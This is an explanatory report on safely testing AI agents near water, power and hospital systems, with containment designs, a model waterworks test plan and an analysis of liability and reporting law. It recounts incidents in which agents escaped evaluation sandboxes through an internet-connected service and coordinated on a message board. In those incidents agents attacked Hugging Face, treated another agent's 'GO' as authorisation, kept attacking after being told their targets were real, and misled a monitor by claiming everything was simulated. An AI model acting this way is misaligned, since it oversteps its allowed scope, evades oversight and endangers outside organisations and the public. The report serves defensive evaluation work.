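An agent may carry on with a test that has gone wrong, even when its instructions tell it to stop. A test near power, water or hospital systems therefore needs limits that hold whether or not the agent obeys. How strict they need to be depends on what the agent could affect. For example, an agent that can send commands to a working programmable logic controller needs stricter limits than one that can only write a plan, because its commands could stop a real pump.

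### From a written plan to a working plant

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises Australian organisations on cyber security, recommends introducing agents gradually and increasing their autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature (ASD, 2026). That advice is about using agents for defence, but the same approach suits tests. The table lists settings from safest to most dangerous. Each setting must meet its own conditions and all those listed above it.

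| Setting | What it can measure | What it cannot measure | Conditions from published guidance | Inferred conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written planning | What the agent knows about industrial systems | Whether the plan would work | More autonomy only as confidence grows | No tools; an invented plant |
| Software simulation | Whether the agent can carry out an attack over many steps | How real devices and staff respond | No internet by default; a sealed sandbox; written scope; a solvable task; live monitoring | Reserved names and addresses; one agent at a time |
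| Isolated hardware testbed | How real controllers respond, even to a harmless scan | Conditions at a particular plant | Human approval for high-impact actions; a tested emergency shutdown | No radio or cellular links; a safety system the agent cannot reach |
| An operator's disconnected spare equipment | Whether the plant's own settings would stop the agent | How the whole plant and its staff respond | Equipment offline during the test | New passwords; a second spare; a full reset afterwards |
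| A live system | Whether staff notice, and how quickly service recovers | The worst case, because testers have to stop before it | Planned outages where possible; a team that can halt the test | No agent able to send commands; staffed manual fallback |

In a planning test, the main danger is the plan the agent writes, because a sound plan for attacking a real, named waterworks would be useful to a criminal. Using an invented waterworks tests the same knowledge.

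A simulation can make an agent look better or worse than it is. AISI built its newer range, Zero Energy, to resemble a well-protected research company. According to Help Net Security, AISI turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well on the simulated machines, which may have made the agents' task easier. But the range also lacked the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate, and those systems might have given the agents an easier way in.

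Testers can learn things from hardware that they cannot learn from a simulation. For example, they could put 50 controllers on a bench, scan them and count how many freeze.

A utility's own spare PLC is even more informative, because it can run the same program as the one at the well. But it may also hold the same password, and if that password ends up in the agent's logs, someone who reads them could use it to get into the live plant. The utility should change the password before the test and reset the device before returning it to storage. It also needs a second spare in case the PLC at the well fails in the meantime.

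### No route out

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, cyber evaluations must run in a sandbox with no internet access except a connection to the model's API, which the test software uses to send text to the model and receive its replies. Testers must check this set-up before every evaluation. Without such a check, Irregular's internet connection stayed open for months while the model was told in its prompts that there was none.

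Testers have to block an agent's direct access to outside systems and also trace what each permitted service can itself contact. OpenAI's sandboxes could not contact the internet, but they could contact an internal service that could go online to fetch software packages. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents exploited flaws in this service to send their own requests through it. They also left files there for other agents to read, which is how the message board began.

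A design review can miss mistakes. A specialist company helped AISI build the Zero Energy range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. A misconfigured router still let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. That mistake was inside the range, but a similar one at its boundary could let models reach systems outside it.

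Anthropic asks its partners to test the sandbox from the inside as well as the outside. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet access during this check, and ideally it sits inside a second sandbox.

Testing whether a model can escape may reveal a route, but it can't prove that none exists. A model with a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over 1,000 attempts, it would escape about ten times. Testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts to rule out a chance of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. For equipment that could hurt somebody, physically disconnecting it is far easier than running that many tests.

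### Names, scope and a way to finish

One agent attacked a real company because its fictional target had the same name as a real web address. Testers can avoid this by using reserved names. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as .test, under which nobody can register a public website. They also reserve private address ranges that do not work across the public internet.

Private addresses give less protection inside a utility, because its own controllers probably use them too. If someone connected a test network to the plant's, the fictional pump and the real one could have the same address. Reserved names are also less realistic, since an agent may recognise .test and conclude that nothing it does matters. A tester who wants a more convincing name can register one and leave it unused.

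Anthropic requires every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also wants testers to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, but the claim would then be false, and the agent may explain away signs that its targets are real.

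Clear wording seems to help. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the prompts and software of its released products. But one agent is enough to break into a waterworks, and if roughly 700 agents would otherwise have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven.

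Kumari reports that in AISI's follow-up tests, Mythos 5 continued its attack even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people unconnected with the evaluation. Evaluators should still prompt the agent to stop at any sign of a real system, but ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* rightly warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

Agents are more likely to leave the permitted route when it leads nowhere. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 made up 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

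(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Anthropic and AISI now both require a check that a task has a solution, although an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. For a waterworks exercise, a person could complete the intended route first. The agent may still find a different route, as long as it stays in scope.

A test should also end automatically when the agent reaches its goal, and the prompt should allow the agent to give up without penalty. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board already had the correct flag, but some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the scoring also checked how an agent got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scoring made no such check, so the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

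A time limit would help too, because OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and use the message board. But it would hide some abilities, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than 40 hours to take over Zero Energy.

### Someone who can halt the run

Anthropic asks its partners to monitor each model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout a run, and to end any run that leaves its scope. In Anthropic's own evaluations, an automatic filter now blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

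OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have been ample time to act.

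The same timetable would be too slow near a pump or a breaker. Two half-hour steps add up to an hour, and the fastest run described from Booz Allen's laboratory took about 16 minutes. The people running a physical test can work out the time they have:

Time to notice + time to decide + time to shut down < time before harm

If the left side is larger, the run should pause automatically at the first alert, and staff can then decide whether to resume it. Staff should also watch the network traffic and the water level, as well as what the model writes. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

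After any unexplained contact with the outside, a tester should also stop the whole series of evaluations, not just the current run, until somebody has found the cause. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet. The people who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not know what this meant. They closed one known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

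It helps to agree in advance on what counts as a warning. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises the definition as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone directing it to. Under that definition, staff don't have to show that the agent caused or intended harm.

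The July outage is also a reason to limit how many agents run at once. Nobody had told the agents to disable the package service, but their sustained activity overwhelmed it, and a PLC has far less capacity than a data centre's server. The limit of one agent at a time is an inference from this outage and from the way agents shared methods, since none of the three organisations' published rules sets a maximum. Staff also have to wipe the test environment between runs, because later agents at AISI found accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

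### Approval, fallback and the float switch

ASD recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Booz Allen's rule for its robotic arm was an example. The approval has to come from a person authorised to give it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it had no permission to run code on a real company's system. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on.

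At a waterworks testbed, the safest form of approval would be a key switch in the wire between the programmable logic controller (PLC) and the pump. An engineer who understands the process would read each command and turn the key only if the result would be harmless. An agent could not turn the key by sending a message. This recommendation is an inference from the "GO" case and from how pumps work.

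The agent should have no connection to the float switch. Staff should test the switch before the first run, because it may have been broken for years. The Triton attackers benefited from a key left in the wrong position, so before each run someone should check that every such key is in the safe position and then remove it.

If the test involves a utility's own equipment, staff also need to be able to run the real service without that equipment. A utility that could not do this by hand for a weekend would be a poor host for a test. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that Australian authorities already expect infrastructure operators to be ready to isolate vital systems for three months.

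Hospitals need two further precautions, though both are inferences. A device under test should not be attached to a patient. An infusion pump, for example, can empty into a measuring cylinder instead. Test records should describe invented patients, because an agent that reads a copy of a real record has exposed it even if the agent never leaves the sandbox.

### What AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI changed

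All three organisations paused some of their work after the incidents and tightened their rules before resuming. AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it paused | Its highest-risk cyber evaluations | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and its own more briefly; some training | Two weeks of one kind of training for models intended for release |
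| Internet access | Staff have to justify it for each evaluation | Off by default, with a check before each evaluation | None for high-risk work, directly or through another service, apart from a store of cached content |
| Monitoring | Can flag or block actions during a run | Blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Reads the reasoning in all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
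| Broken tasks | Checks that the intended route works | Partners confirm that there is a solution | Training rewards models for stopping safely |
| Progress | Most evaluations could resume by 1 October | Outside evaluations had resumed by 31 August | Some research was slowly resuming on 26 August |

AISI had already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgement soon enough. A limit that suits one model may be too loose for the next, so the tester has to review it for each new model.

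OpenAI now puts two layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computing cluster. It used its training pause to strengthen these research environments and test them with its own attacks. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if on-call staff do not respond.

The evidence that these changes work comes mostly from the organisations themselves. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking the sandbox's outer boundary. It did find set-up mistakes that models had used, though no outside system was compromised. An earlier search had missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

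Better models may reduce the danger, but not enough to relax the limits. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 each did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may be a poor guide to how they would act at a real waterworks.

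### What human testers already have to do

People tested plants for weaknesses long before AI agents existed, and they have rules for doing it. The NIST guide to operational technology (OT) by Stouffer and colleagues advises special care with penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It recommends a replicated, virtual or simulated system as an alternative to the working one. If the working system has to be tested, its owner may need to take it offline first, preferably during a planned outage. Testers who attack only the office network are supposed to take extra care that nothing spreads to the OT. This precaution might have prevented the accident in which consultants froze a gas utility's SCADA system.

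TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 for testing banks and other financial institutions, lets testers attack live systems. They imitate likely attackers, usually over several weeks. Most of the institution's staff aren't told about the test, but a small control team knows and can halt it at any time. The testers need proven experience, and they may not destroy equipment, change data in an uncontrolled way or endanger critical services. Afterwards, they go through the attack with the defenders so that the institution can fix the weaknesses.

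The NIST and TIBER-EU approaches differ partly because a bank can often reverse a wrong payment, but a utility can't recover sewage released into a river. The NIST advice is therefore the better starting point for pumps and breakers. TIBER-EU's control team is still worth adopting, but it can't rely on a weekly meeting or a phone call because an agent may act within minutes.

Neither document was written with agents in mind. Both assume that an owner can choose testers by their record and expect them to recognise a hospital, and this assumption fails for agents. An agent's record is less informative because its developer may update the model between tests, and several agents have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise.

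### Does realism justify the risk?

AISI gave its agents internet access so that the test would not understate their abilities. If a developer relied on a score that was too low and released the model with weak safeguards, the public would bear the risk. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of this trade-off. It still permits internet access in some evaluations if the testers can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

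People who drink a town's water never agreed to take part in a test, and they gain little from a more accurate score. On the strictest view, no measurement can justify any risk to them.

A strict ban on any risk to outsiders would rule out almost all testing, because even a well-sealed simulation has a small chance of failing. Utilities would also have to guess about attacks that criminals are already attempting. A more workable rule is to accept a risk to outsiders only if no safer test could answer the question and the answer would change somebody's decision.

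Few tests with open internet access would meet that standard. Agents mostly need the internet for tools and manuals, which testers can download beforehand. The extra realism also matters only when a result is close to the threshold for a decision. Suppose a developer restricts any model that succeeds in at least 20% of runs. If a model succeeds in 40% offline, the developer can already decide to restrict it, because internet access would probably only raise the figure. If it succeeds in 15%, access might change the decision, but the developer could allow for that by setting the threshold for offline tests at 10%.

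Using real devices in a test is easier to justify than giving the agent real internet access. Real programmable logic controllers (PLCs) respond differently from simulated ones, and Zhou and colleagues showed that a test can use commercial PLCs without connecting them to anyone's water supply.

The usual argument for physical separation is that it removes the weakness agents exploited at OpenAI. The sandboxes there were supposed to be offline, so a sceptic could cite them as a failure of isolation, but they had a filtered connection. Software decided which requests could pass, and the agents found flaws in it. A testbed with no cable, modem or radio link to the outside has no such filter to exploit.

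Completely separating a testbed from outside networks is right, but harder than it sounds, because the most capable models usually run in their developers' data centres. A testbed that uses one needs a connection to it, and Anthropic's rules make an exception for that connection. Complete separation would require running the model on a computer inside the testbed. This is possible with an open-weight model, but a developer may refuse to send out a copy of its best model in case somebody steals it.

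The practical alternative is a separate relay that holds the login details and passes only text between the testbed and the model. This is still a filtered connection, but a much simpler one than a service that fetches software from the internet. The testbed and a working plant need no such compromise and should have no connection at all, not even a shared maintenance laptop.

### Should a live system ever be used?

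A live plant is the only place to find out whether the night operator would notice a false tank level or how long a crew would take to reach the well. No testbed reproduces all of a plant's past repairs and improvised connections.

The case against letting an agent look for the answers is stronger. Testers have to stop before anyone loses water, so they would not see the outcome that worries them most. A normally harmless scan may freeze an old controller before any monitor can react, and requiring human approval only for commands would not prevent this. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance from cyber agencies in five countries, advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. That guidance is about ordinary use, where the agent has a useful job to do. There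 is less reason to give such access to an agent instructed to attack.

Evaluators should not test an agent that can send anything to a plant's equipment while people depend on that equipment. There are safer ways to answer the same questions. The agent can look for a route on a testbed, and experienced human testers can then read the plant's settings to check whether the route exists there. The utility can test its staff with a drill in which a supervisor hands the operator a card saying that the tank level on the screen is wrong.

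An agent could also study a live plant through a one-way gateway that copies readings out and lets nothing back in, so the agent could not move any valves. This would test whether it understands the plant well enough to work out from real data what each valve does. The readings would still be confidential.

### A plan for a model waterworks

Suppose the small waterworks wants to know whether an agent that got into its office network could overfill the tank. The hypothetical plan below combines published rules with the inferred limits.

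The physical model has a real programmable logic controller (PLC), a small pump and a 100-litre tank in a locked room. The pump moves 10 litres a minute from a barrel into the tank, which is normally 60% full. An independent float switch cuts the pump's power when the tank is 90% full, and a tray catches any overflow. The agent starts on a simulated office computer.

1. **Decide what the result is for.** The utility agrees in writing that it will replace the contractor's remote login if the agent starts overfilling the tank in even one of 30 runs.
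2. **Build and name.** Staff use .test names, invented passwords and logins that expire after each run. They remove every modem and keep a clean copy of the PLC's program.
3. **Solve it by hand.** A person completes the attack by the intended route, which confirms that it works.
4. **Check the seal.** With the pump's power off, staff try to contact outside addresses from every machine. A model then tries to escape under supervision.
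5. **Try the safeguards.** An engineer lifts the float switch by hand, presses the emergency button and times how long each takes to stop the pump.
6. **Write the prompt.** It lists the machines in scope and the permitted actions. It tells the agent not to contact anything else, to stop if a system might be real, and that it may give up without penalty.
7. **Run one agent at a time.** One person watches the agent and its network traffic. An engineer watches the tank and holds the key that lets the PLC move the pump.
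8. **Clean up.** Staff wipe the computers after each run and restore the PLC's program from the clean copy.

If the engineer turns the key and the agent then keeps the pump running, the tank goes from 60% to 90% full in three minutes. If the engineer needs 30 seconds to notice a problem, 30 to decide and 5 to press the button, the response takes 65 seconds, which leaves time to spare even before the float switch acts. With a 30-minute response and no float switch, the pump could have moved 300 litres, three times what the tank holds.

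| Stop condition | What happens at once | Before anyone restarts |
|---|---|---|
| The pump starts to overfill the tank on the agent's command | The run ends and counts as a success for the agent | Staff restore the PLC |
| Any attempt to contact an address not on the list | The connection to the model closes automatically | Staff find the cause; the whole series waits |
| The agent writes that a target may be real | The run pauses | Staff confirm what the target is |
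| A machine fails, or the intended route no longer works | The run ends and does not count | A person completes the route again |
| The tank reaches 85% | The engineer cuts the pump's power | Staff check why nobody acted sooner |
| The float switch trips | The run ends | Staff inspect the switch and the PLC |
| The watcher leaves or loses the display | The run pauses automatically | Two people are present and can see everything |
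| Signs of an earlier agent's work | The series ends | Staff rebuild the computers from clean copies |

The key affects what the test can measure. If an agent sends the right command and then waits for approval, the test shows that it could start the pump, but not whether it would have done so against orders. To decide about the remote login, the utility only needs to know whether the agent could start the pump.

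Thirty runs of eight hours each would take 240 hours, or 480 hours of staff time with two people present. Model fees would be a smaller expense, about $5,000 for 30 runs at the $168 that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost. The staff time is a good reason to keep the series short. However, an eight-hour limit would miss a slower agent unless staff saved its progress, switched the pump off overnight and continued the run the next day.

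Even if the agent failed in all 30 runs, its true success rate could be as high as about 10%, because an agent that succeeds 9.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The utility would therefore have no grounds to call the remote login safe. If the agent succeeded once, an engineer could check the real plant for the same weakness by reading its settings, without sending any commands to the well.

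## Who has to agree to a test, and who has to be told when it goes wrong?

The owner of the computers has to agree to a security test. If a test goes wrong and an agent gets into somebody else's computers, the developer often has no legal duty to tell their owner. Most laws on AI incidents apply only after serious harm, and they require a report to a government office, not to the waterworks or hospital.

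### Whose permission counts

A hired security tester does things that would be crimes without permission. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The British equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, under which consent has to come from somebody entitled to control access to the program or data. In both countries, permission normally has to come from the organisation that runs the computer. A developer cannot authorise its own agent to enter a stranger's network, even by writing permission into the prompt. Permission also has limits, so a contract to test a water utility's office network does not cover an attack on its pump controller.

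A utility may not control every system it depends on. The small waterworks could permit a test of its SCADA server, but its website may be on a hosting firm's computer, and the contractor's remote login may run through another company's service. Those companies would have to agree too. A hospital that keeps its records in a supplier's cloud would likewise need the supplier's agreement.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US federal appeals court held that users' consent did not entitle a company to keep collecting their data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. According to Mondaq, the same court is now considering how the law applies to AI agents that act for users. Its decision may affect agents that log in with a customer's or contractor's account.

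### An intrusion that nobody planned

A person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems as the agents did would be committing a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. Nobody can prosecute an agent, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the people or the company behind it intended or knew. The main offences require different mental states:

| Offence | Required for the access or act | Required for the damage |
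|---|---|---|
| CFAA: obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage needed |
| CFAA: intentional damage | Knowingly sending code or a command | Intent |
| CFAA: reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent to get access, knowing that it is unauthorised | No damage needed |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knowing that the act is unauthorised | Intent or recklessness about impairing a computer |
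| Computer Misuse Act, section 3ZA | Knowing that the act is unauthorised | Intent or recklessness about serious damage, such as disrupting water, energy or health services |

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company could be liable for reckless damage if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. But the access must still be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless. OpenAI intended its agents to break into test machines, but there is no sign that it intended them to break into Hugging Face.

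In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI and how the case differed from the Morris worm. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread far faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers. A court upheld his conviction in 1991. The important difference is that Morris designed his program to enter strangers' computers, so he intended the access and was surprised only by the damage.

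Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a remote software update from Porsche allegedly damaged customers' cars. The court found that the car owner who sued had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had sent the update to those cars on purpose, and the ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

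A prosecutor would have a better case if staff had seen a warning and carried on. Weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent getting onto the internet, and the evaluations later restarted. But knowing that something might happen is not the same as intending it. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment behind every decision to remove a safeguard, because the record can help defeat a claim of recklessness. The record could also support such a claim if it shows that the company foresaw the danger and did little about it.

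Enforcement may nevertheless become stricter. An executive order of June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the section 1 offence requires intent, and asks whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should be a crime. Section 3ZA, which carries a maximum penalty of up to life imprisonment, may not cover an attack on a waterworks if the evaluator believed that the sandbox was closed, because the evaluator would not have known that any unauthorised act was taking place.

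Victims can also sue under the CFAA for certain kinds of harm, including impaired medical treatment and threats to public health or safety. But the law rules out claims over the negligent design of software, and a developer could argue that this covers a sandbox that let an agent escape.

An ordinary negligence claim may therefore be more promising. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, the victim would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Every new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Some experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* worry that calling an AI "rogue" gives companies a way to avoid liability. That would be a poor defence to negligence, because the court would look at what people did to contain the agent.

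### Can a hospital agree on behalf of its patients?

Computer-misuse law requires only the operator's consent to a test. Patients and customers don't have to agree, although they would suffer most of the harm if a pump or a laboratory server failed.

There is a case for letting the operator decide whether to allow a test. A water company cannot ask every household before it does anything risky, and if every customer had a veto, it could not run even a useful drill. It already decides when to close a main for repairs, and a regulator or an elected council can hold it to account.

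Customers usually cannot choose another water company, and a patient in intensive care cannot go elsewhere during a test. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for research that adds to the patient's risk, and a hospital's IT department should meet at least the same standard. A test can also harm people who have no relationship with the hospital, such as patients who wait longer at a neighbouring hospital.

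An operator can reasonably accept its own losses from a test, but it should impose on customers only the kinds of inconvenience it could already impose, such as a short outage announced in advance. It should not accept a risk of injury on their behalf. These limits are an ethical judgement, not a rule of computer-misuse law. If an agent leaves the test and reaches a different utility, the first operator's consent does not cover what happens there, because neither the second operator nor its customers agreed to the test.

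### Five reporting laws

State laws in California and New York and the EU's AI Act put the duty to report incidents on AI developers, while the US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) and the EU's NIS2 directive put it on the operators of the affected services.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover a model under test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
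| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Injury, death or catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception | 15 days; 24 hours in some emergencies | In force | Yes, but only above those thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to a new state office | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Apparently |
| EU AI Act and its code | Developer to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days under the code | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Unclear before release |
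| CIRCIA | Operator to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | Not yet in force | Makes no difference |
| NIS2 | Operator to a national authority or response team | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours and a month | In force through national laws | Makes no difference |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including unreleased ones. It requires a report if a loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or if a "catastrophic risk" comes about. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

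KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation involved. But the law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts an incident during an evaluation only if the model deceived its own developer and the evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. The attack seems to have fallen outside the law mainly because it hurt nobody and did no catastrophic damage. An injury at a waterworks would be covered even if it happened during a test.

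A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most events count as critical safety incidents only after somebody has been harmed. If an agent left a pump in a dangerous state but nobody had been hurt yet, the developer might have no duty to warn anyone.

New York's RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model (IRMI), which suggests that an incident can be reportable even if the model hasn't been released. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the final version as closer to California's law, so its thresholds may leave a gap similar to California's.

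The EU's AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". The failure of a pump that staff can restart by hand would probably not qualify. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, gives developers two days to report such a disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

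The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape may not count as real-world testing. A developer retesting a model it has already released, as OpenAI was doing with GPT-5.6 Sol, has a weaker claim to the exemption.

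CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its duties depend on a CISA rule that was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026)), but the only water systems it named were those serving more than 3,300 people, and most American water systems are smaller than that.

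### An agent changes a pump on day 0

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model, and its agent accidentally gets into the control system of an American waterworks that serves 3,000 people. A full tank supplies the town for eight hours. The pump normally starts when the tank falls to 60%, but the agent changes this to 20%. The water keeps flowing, so nobody notices that the town often has much less water in reserve.

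On day 12 a four-hour power cut stops the pump while the tank is 25% full. That is two hours' supply, so the town loses pressure. At the old setting, the tank would have held at least 4.8 hours' supply, enough to outlast the cut. The operator finds the wrong set point, assumes the contractor mistyped it, and corrects it.

| Day | What happens | Who has to report under the law of early December 2026 |
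|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent changes the set point | Nobody, because nobody knows |
| 12 | The town loses pressure and has to boil its water | The waterworks tells its customers and the state's drinking-water regulator, but does not suspect an intrusion |
| 40 | The developer finds the run in its logs | Nobody: there was no injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion |
| 41 | The developer decides to email the waterworks | Nobody: the developer is acting voluntarily, and CIRCIA is not in force |

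None of these laws requires the developer to tell the waterworks. If the developer stayed silent, the waterworks would go on blaming the contractor, and the security gap that let the agent in would remain unfixed.

If the outage had injured a resident, SB 53 would probably require a report by day 55, which is 15 days after the discovery and 43 days after the injury. The report would still go to the state. New York's law, once in force, would presumably set the deadline at day 43 if it applied to the model.

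CIRCIA's three-day reporting period starts when the operator reasonably believes that an incident has happened. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains that the operator need not have finished its investigation by then. A larger waterworks that believed the email on day 41 would have until day 44 to report. The statute exempts incidents that a tester causes in good faith at the owner's request, but this owner made no such request.

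In Europe, a developer that had signed the code might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office by day 45. A waterworks covered by NIS2 would send an early warning by day 42, a fuller notice by day 44 and a final report about a month later. But NIS2 mostly applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or a turnover above €10 million, so a waterworks this small would often be exempt.

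The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to ask whether their contracts with AI companies and evaluation vendors require notice of such incidents. A hospital that buys AI software could insist on this requirement, but the waterworks in the example has no contract with the developer and had probably never heard of the test.

### Promises, audits and kill switches

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies could start at once, without waiting for Congress, and an auditor might ask why a developer took 40 days to read its logs. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the reported terms do not include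 a promise to warn the owner of an affected system. No specialist testing firms or government institutes signed it, although agents have left tests run by both.

Binding rules could fill those gaps. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require audits, let the government license independent assessors and allow the commerce secretary to restrict a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its original text would also stop states from adding their own incident-reporting duties, so California might be unable to close the gap in SB 53. A later outline from one of the bill's sponsors would keep stricter state laws.

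Opponents worry that binding rules would slow useful testing, since an evaluator who needed approval for every run would do fewer runs. Strict reporting duties might also discourage developers from searching old logs. Deadlines that start at discovery already give companies a reason not to look, and Anthropic found its incidents in a search that no law required.

These are good objections to slow approvals and heavy penalties, but they are weaker against a duty to warn. A notice sent after a test does not delay it, and OpenAI has managed to inform more than 100 organisations. The simplest improvement would be to require developers to tell the owner of an affected system within a day of finding an intrusion, even if it caused no harm. The rule would also need a deadline for reviewing logs, so that developers could not avoid the duty by leaving them unread.

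The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Companies would have 15 days to report such incidents, and could have to pay up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The bill was still in a House committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

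Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, a loss of control covers any case in which a model pursues a goal that nobody intended, including by disobeying instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure". Nobody has to be injured, but the incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, so a test would arguably stop being red-teaming once the agent reached a real pump. A developer could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, which could leave out an unreleased model.

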